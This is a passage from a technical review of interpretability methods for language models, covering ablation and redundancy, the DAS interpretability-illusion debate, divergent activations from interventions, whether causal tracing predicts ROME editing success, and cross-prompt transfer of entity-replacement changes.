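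Mueller suggests greedy searches of this kind as a compromise. They work well for preemption, because a researcher can ablate a known component and see which others become important, but they are less useful for overdetermination. In the example of min(1, *a* + *b*), ablating either component alone has no effect, so starting with single ablations gives the researcher no reason to choose either one first.

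A less compute-intensive remedy is to intervene in both directions. Mueller recommends ablating active components and also activating inactive ones. Chen and colleagues apply part of this idea to existing search algorithms by running them once with noising and once with denoising. They classify connections found only by denoising as alternatives, those found only by noising as parts that the model needs together, and those found by both as additive. This roughly doubles the computation instead of multiplying it by the number of combinations. However, the two searches have to be equally strict, or additive connections will end up in the wrong class.

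A researcher who ran both searches would still miss the backup in the preemption example, because its activation is the same on both prompts. Activating it artificially, as Mueller proposes, would reveal it. But the researcher has to choose how strongly to activate it, and the result shows only what the component can do.

More varied prompts can separate components that only seem redundant. In Mueller's example, one component detects geographical terms, another detects political terms, and both promote the names of countries. They may always act together on a narrow set of questions, but a wider set would include cases where only one is active. Adding Steven Spielberg to the comparison between Merkel and Gates serves the same purpose. Varying the prompts takes little extra work, although it can't separate two components that do the same thing.

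How much of this effort is worthwhile depends on how common complete redundancy is. Mueller concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that causes in neural networks usually add up, as do the partial answers that Chughtai and colleagues found in factual recall. When contributions add up, removing any one of them changes the logit difference. Self-repair is also usually incomplete, so removing an important component still tends to have a measurable effect. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components matter far more than the rest, so a circuit search will normally find them even if their effects look smaller than they are.

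There is good reason to trust a positive result from a single ablation, but not a negative one. Mueller adds that models may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and single ablations would then systematically miss the more redundant kinds.

McGrath and colleagues' comparison between a component's direct contribution to the answer and the effect of ablating it can show where to look for combinations. If the direct contribution is much larger, something is compensating, and it makes sense to repeat the search with that component ablated. This works for attention heads that write to the last position, but not for an MLP layer that retrieves Merkel's language at her name. That layer makes no direct contribution to the answer, so the comparison would not reveal that another layer had taken over.

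## Does a successful intervention show that the model itself works that way?

An intervention that changes the answer can mislead researchers about how the model works, just as one that changes nothing can miss a real cause. Suppose a researcher alters one direction in an MLP layer's activations on the Merkel prompt, and the answer changes from "German" to "English". The layer may already have encoded Merkel's language, or it may have contributed nothing to the answer until the researcher altered it.

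### Switching on a dormant pathway

Patching a whole layer replaces everything it computes, although only a small part of that may concern the fact. Researchers therefore also patch single directions. Let $h$ be a component's activation on the prompt they want to change, $h'$ its activation on the other prompt, and $v$ a direction of length one. The patched activation is

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (v \cdot h' - v \cdot h)\,v$$

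This patch copies the value along $v$ from the other prompt and leaves all directions at right angles to $v$ unchanged. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds $v$ by optimising for the direction whose patch best produces the desired answer.

The patch can work only if the value along $v$ differs between the prompts and changing it affects the answer. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that $v$ can get these two properties from two unrelated directions. One differs between the prompts but affects nothing later in the model. The other could affect the answer but is dormant, meaning it has the same value on both prompts. Patching either one alone does nothing, but patching a direction halfway between them can change the answer.

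Their example is a tiny network that outputs whatever number $x$ it receives. It has three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$$

Only the third unit carries the number to the output. The table shows what happens when the input is 1 and the patch comes from a run with input 5:

| Direction patched | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
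| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Halfway between first and second | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch looks like a complete success, but it works through the second unit, which is always zero in an ordinary run.

MLP layers offer many opportunities for this. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer has 3,072 hidden activations but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its hidden activations have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS on the MLP in layer 8, which sits between two groups of heads in the indirect object circuit. The earlier group signals which of the two names came first, and the name movers use this signal to choose a name. For comparison, the researchers also searched the residual stream after the same layer. The table shows how much of the original logit difference each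 patch removed. Above 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average:

| Location | Direction found by DAS | Same direction without the part that has no effect | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP in layer 8 | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

For the residual stream, "no effect" means that the part cannot affect where the name movers attend. The residual-stream direction passes both checks. The MLP direction loses most of its effect when the part that cannot influence the output by itself is removed, and patching the whole MLP slightly strengthens the original answer.

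The same thing happened with facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching one direction could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction that has no influence, and patching the layer's entire hidden activation had almost no effect. They recommend searching in the residual stream, which everything at a position passes through, and checking what writes and reads any direction the search finds.

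### The published reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a faithful direction can easily include a component that those layers ignore.

They support this with the tiny network. Everyone accepts the third unit as a genuine direction, but part of it doesn't affect the output. When they remove that part and patch with what remains, the output is 1.8 instead of 5, so this genuine direction fails the test.

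However, this calculation leaves the remaining direction shorter than the length of one that the patching formula requires. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would only strengthen their objection, but by the formula it brings the output back to 5. Rescaling does the same for the illusory direction, because only one direction affects the output in a single-output network. The test therefore can't distinguish the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues had already cautioned that the distinction is artificial there, since rotating the hidden units swaps the two directions' roles.

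Wu and colleagues also point out in their reply that the MLP patch changed GPT-2's choice of name in only 4.2% of cases. They usually see much higher figures, such as about 85% in a study of the model Alpaca, and regard 4.2% as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a component that removes nearly half of the logit difference is important even if it can't change the answer alone. Wu and colleagues' objection is weaker for facts, where the patches did change the answer.

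The MLP belongs in the circuit only if it contributes to the answer in an ordinary run. The whole-layer result suggests that it doesn't, or that it makes two contributions that cancel. Makelov and colleagues consider cancellation unlikely, partly because they expect to find such directions in every MLP layer that lies between two communicating components. They also replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and found a direction with an even stronger effect. That direction seems unlikely to reflect anything the layer had learned.

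### States the model does not normally enter

Combining parts of two activations often produces one that the model would never compute. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with activations that fill a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. They prove that repeatedly patching single coordinates will eventually produce an activation outside the region of natural activations, unless that region is a box aligned with the coordinate axes.

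They also found such divergence in practice with three common methods, including DAS. Some interventions deliberately go further. Grant and colleagues note that Lindsey and colleagues multiplied some feature values by up to 15. Adding Gaussian noise to the subject's tokens probably causes divergence too.

An unnatural activation is harmless if its difference from natural activations doesn't affect the computation in question. For example, a difference that lies entirely in directions that don't affect a layer's output doesn't undermine a claim about that output, but it could still invalidate a claim about the individual steps inside the layer.

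The harmful kind activates something that stays silent on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues construct a network that assigns an input to class A if three units have a positive sum, and otherwise to class B. Each class has two possible inputs. To turn B into A, a researcher adds the difference between the classes' average activations:

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
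| A, first | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first, plus difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second, plus difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The intervention succeeds on both B inputs, but on the first it works through unit 3, which is never active for a natural A or B input. A researcher who looked only at the classification would conclude that the averages capture how the network recognises A.

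An intervention can also have side effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, the same patch produces class A in some contexts and an unrelated class C in others, including contexts where no natural input would produce C. Nobody can test every context, so Grant and colleagues recommend testing an intervention in varied contexts and reporting how far it moves activations from their natural range.

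Their remedy adds a penalty to the DAS search. Let $\hat{h}$ be the patched activation and $\bar{h}$ the average of natural activations that have the properties the patch is supposed to produce. The penalty is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat{h} - \bar{h} \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\frac{\hat{h} \cdot \bar{h}}{\lVert \hat{h} \rVert\, \lVert \bar{h} \rVert}$$

It is small when the two vectors are close together and point in the same direction. For a patch that should change Merkel's language to English, $\bar{h}$ could be an average over native English speakers who resemble her in other relevant ways.

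In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced the divergence without making the patches less accurate. On artificial data, a modified version reduced the distance between patched and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy stayed above 99%. The directions it found also worked better on new classes, which is some evidence that they were closer to what the network uses.

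Grant and colleagues call this only a first step. The penalty also discourages harmless divergence, and a smaller divergence can still activate a hidden pathway. An average of natural activations isn't always natural. In the example with three units, the average of the two A inputs sums to zero, so the network wouldn't classify it as A.

### Editing facts in the wrong place

After causal tracing pointed to MLP layers in the middle of the model, Meng and colleagues edited facts there with a method called ROME. The edits worked, which seemed to confirm that these layers store the facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* tested this reasoning by comparing the tracing results with the success of the edits for each fact.

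The study used 652 CounterFact records that GPT-J completes correctly. Causal tracing placed many of these facts outside layers 4 to 9, the usual range for editing. For each of nine layers, the study measured the tracing effect and then used ROME to insert the false answer, scoring the edit by

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}}(\text{false}) - p_{\text{before}}(\text{false})}{1 - p_{\text{before}}(\text{false})}$$

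A rewrite score of 1 means that the edited model is certain of the false answer. If editing worked best where the model stores a fact, facts with a strong tracing effect at a layer should be easier to edit there. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

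ROME's high success rate makes these figures look more dramatic than they are. The average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. The edits therefore worked about equally well across facts, which left little variation for tracing to explain. The 94.7% probably reflects mainly how much worse ROME did at the last layer.

The conclusion doesn't depend on ROME alone. The study also tried three other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. On average, the choice of layer then explained only 58.5% of the variation, leaving much more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It added most on a task designed to resemble causal tracing, in which the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite noise on the subject. The overall result also held in GPT-2 XL and on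 a second dataset.

Causal tracing was more useful for choosing which token to target than which layer. It pointed to the subject's last token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

### Why do the edits work anyway?

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* suggests that an edit in one layer can override what many others contribute, because the residual stream accumulates information gradually. Many layers could then store a given fact, even though only some do. The paper notes that this would be surprising, since swapping a transformer's layers severely damages the model. That damage suggests that it matters where information enters.

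Makelov and colleagues explain the result with dormant pathways. ROME changes the matrix $W$ that turns an MLP layer's hidden activations into its output:

$$W' = W + a b^{T}$$

The layer then adds $(b \cdot h)\,a$ to its usual output, where $a$ is a fixed vector scaled in proportion to the hidden activation $h$'s component along the direction $b$. Patching a single direction makes a similar change. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues closely matched ROME's edits with interventions on one direction of the hidden activations. When they removed the part of the direction that has no effect by itself, every rewrite score fell below 0.001.

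So an edit can open a dormant pathway whether or not the layer stored the fact, and a successful edit therefore doesn't show that the fact was there. Makelov and colleagues don't regard opening a pathway as a fault in ROME, because an edit, unlike a patch, is supposed to change how the model works. Their explanation is the most concrete of those offered, although they measured only the new answer's probability and the overall disturbance to the layer's output, not whether related facts changed as they should.

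Hochman and colleagues found redundant paths from a name to a fact. They suggest that edits succeed by changing a necessary step in processing the name, even if the fact isn't stored there. This could explain why edits in early layers succeed. It fits less well with ROME's success in late layers of GPT-J, because in the two models they studied, the name usually needed no further processing after the early or middle layers.

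### Is editing a fair test?

An edit that makes a model answer "Russian" for Merkel has to detect the information that identifies her and add a vector strong enough to outweigh "German". That information is available at her name in many layers. A successful edit therefore shows that the edited layer can distinguish Merkel from other people and influence the answer, but it doesn't show that "German" came from that layer.

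Erasing a fact worked no better as a test in practice. A model can assign "German" a low probability because it has lost the information, or because an edit suppresses the word while the information remains.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* concludes that tracing and editing measure different things: where activations carry a fact, and where changing the weights most effectively alters the answer. The weak correlation between them therefore doesn't refute causal tracing, and successful edits don't confirm it. To support a claim about location with an edit, researchers would at least have to show that the same edit works less well elsewhere. ROME edits usually can't meet this condition because they score highly at nearly all layers.

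### Carrying a change to another question

Another test is to apply the same internal change to a different prompt. If the difference between the Merkel and Gates activations represents the change of person, applying it should have a predictable effect on the answers to other questions about Merkel.

Wang and Xu (2025), in *Functional Abstraction of Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, treat recall as a function that the relation defines, with the subject as its input and the attribute as its output. They used noise and restoration to find activations for each part in Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. The activations for the subject and the relation were in the early layers at their respective tokens, whichever came first in the prompt. They then replaced the subject's activations with those of another subject and checked how often the model's top answer matched its answer when the prompt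 named the new subject. They also compared the answer's probability in the two cases.

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses* that swapping activations largely matches changing the text, even when the activations come from a question about another relation. But agreement on the top answer doesn't show how much of the text change's effect the swap reproduces.

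Chen and colleagues measured the size of the effect. Applied to the running example, their experiment would work like this:

1. Replace Merkel with Gates in two questions about her birthplace, and record how the internal states change halfway through the model.
2. Add a weighted average of these changes to the internal states of a question about Merkel's mother tongue, and run the remaining layers.
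3. Replace Merkel with Gates in the text of the mother-tongue question, and compare the result with that of step 2.

The score is the logarithm of the probability of the right answer for Gates ("English") minus that of his answer to the other question ("Seattle"). Let $\Delta$ be the change in this score when the text changes, and $\hat{\Delta}$ the change produced by the transfer. The measure compares the transfer's average error with the error of predicting no change at all:

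$$\text{share of error removed} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean}\,|\hat{\Delta} - \Delta|}{\text{mean}\,|\Delta|}$$

A perfect transfer scores 100%, and one that does worse than predicting no change scores below zero. The transfer removed 45% of the average error in Qwen2.5-0.5B (from 2.869 to 1.572), 49% in Llama-3.2-1B and 22% in Gemma-2-2B. These figures come from 140 questions in 35 groups, and each group has two replacements and two relations.

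For every model, Chen and colleagues compared the transfer with three alternatives: predicting no change, transferring the change for a different replacement, and copying the change in the other question's output scores instead of its internal states. The transfer did significantly better than all three in Qwen and Llama, but better than only one in Gemma.

Gemma's poor result was largely due to the prompt format. The experiment had omitted a token that Gemma normally receives at the start of every text. When Chen and colleagues restored it, the transfer removed 58% to 68% of the error across three sets of questions and beat all three alternatives on each set. The start token also made the effects of changing the text larger, so the percentages with and without it aren't directly comparable. Even so, researchers who had tested Gemma only without its start token could have wrongly concluded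 that the model represents people or things in a less reusable way.

The results for the other two small models were also less stable than they appeared on the first set of questions. On a third set, the transfer removed about 40% of the error in both models, but it was not significantly better than predicting no change in either.

### The part that depends on the relation

A transfer can reproduce much of the overall effect without capturing how that effect differs between questions. In an invented example, replacing Merkel with Gates in the text shifts the model's preference towards "English" over "Seattle" by 3 points on the mother-tongue question and 1 point on the birthplace question. The shared shift is the average, 2 points towards "English". The relation-specific part is each question's 1-point difference from that average, towards "English" for mother tongue and towards "Seattle"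 for birthplace.

Suppose the transfer moves both questions 2 points towards "English", when the correct shifts are 3 points and 1 point. Its total error is 2 points, compared with 4 points for predicting no change. The transfer therefore halves the error, although it reproduces none of the relation-specific part of the shift.

Something like this happened in the small models. In Llama-3.2-1B, the transfer reduced the overall error by 49% but increased the relation-specific error by 11.4%. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the relation-specific error fell by 8.7%. Without the start token or chat formatting, none of the three small models showed a reduction clearly above zero on any set of questions.

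Larger models did better, but not consistently. On new questions, the relation-specific error fell by 34% to 36% in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, while transferring a different replacement barely reduced it. Both models passed a planned significance test on the first new set, but only Llama passed on the second. Chen and colleagues warn that a small constant push towards each question's own answer would also pass these tests.

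Another experiment shows that the receiving question does influence the effect. Chen and colleagues recorded the change in neutral requests, such as "Tell me about" followed by the name, and added the same change to both questions. This reduced the relation-specific error in 60 to 83 of 99 groups, depending on the model. Random changes and changes for a different replacement reduced it less. Since both questions received the same change, the difference between their responses must come from the questions. This fits the view that a model first retrieves information about the subject and later uses the relation to select from it, but the experiment doesn't identify the components that do the selecting.

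### Same answer or same effect?

Wang and Xu replaced internal states, while Chen and colleagues added a change to them, but this difference probably doesn't explain why their results look so different. When Chen and colleagues tried both operations at the name's tokens, the average errors on their own measure differed by at most 0.06.

The choice of facts may matter more. Wang and Xu included only facts that the models recalled correctly. Chen and colleagues chose theirs from published records without checking whether the models could recall them. One of their questions is who developed the software SLIB, and a model with half a billion parameters may well not have stored the answer. Their measure is still valid for comparing two responses, but it doesn't show that either response involves a stored fact.

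The small models were also very unlikely to give the scored answers. In the original experiments, the median total probability of these answers was between about one in 250 million and one in 40,000, depending on the model. In a separate test, the models wrote their own answers after a transfer from the other relation. Only 5% to 23% of these matched the answer the model gave when the text itself named the replacement.

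The transfer did much better when measured on the next token alone. With each model's usual start token, it removed 88% to 97% of the difference between the probabilities for the original name and those for the replacement. So the same transfer can look nearly perfect or quite poor depending on the measure. Applying both studies' measures to facts that a model demonstrably retrieves would show how much of the disagreement comes from the measures and how much from the facts.
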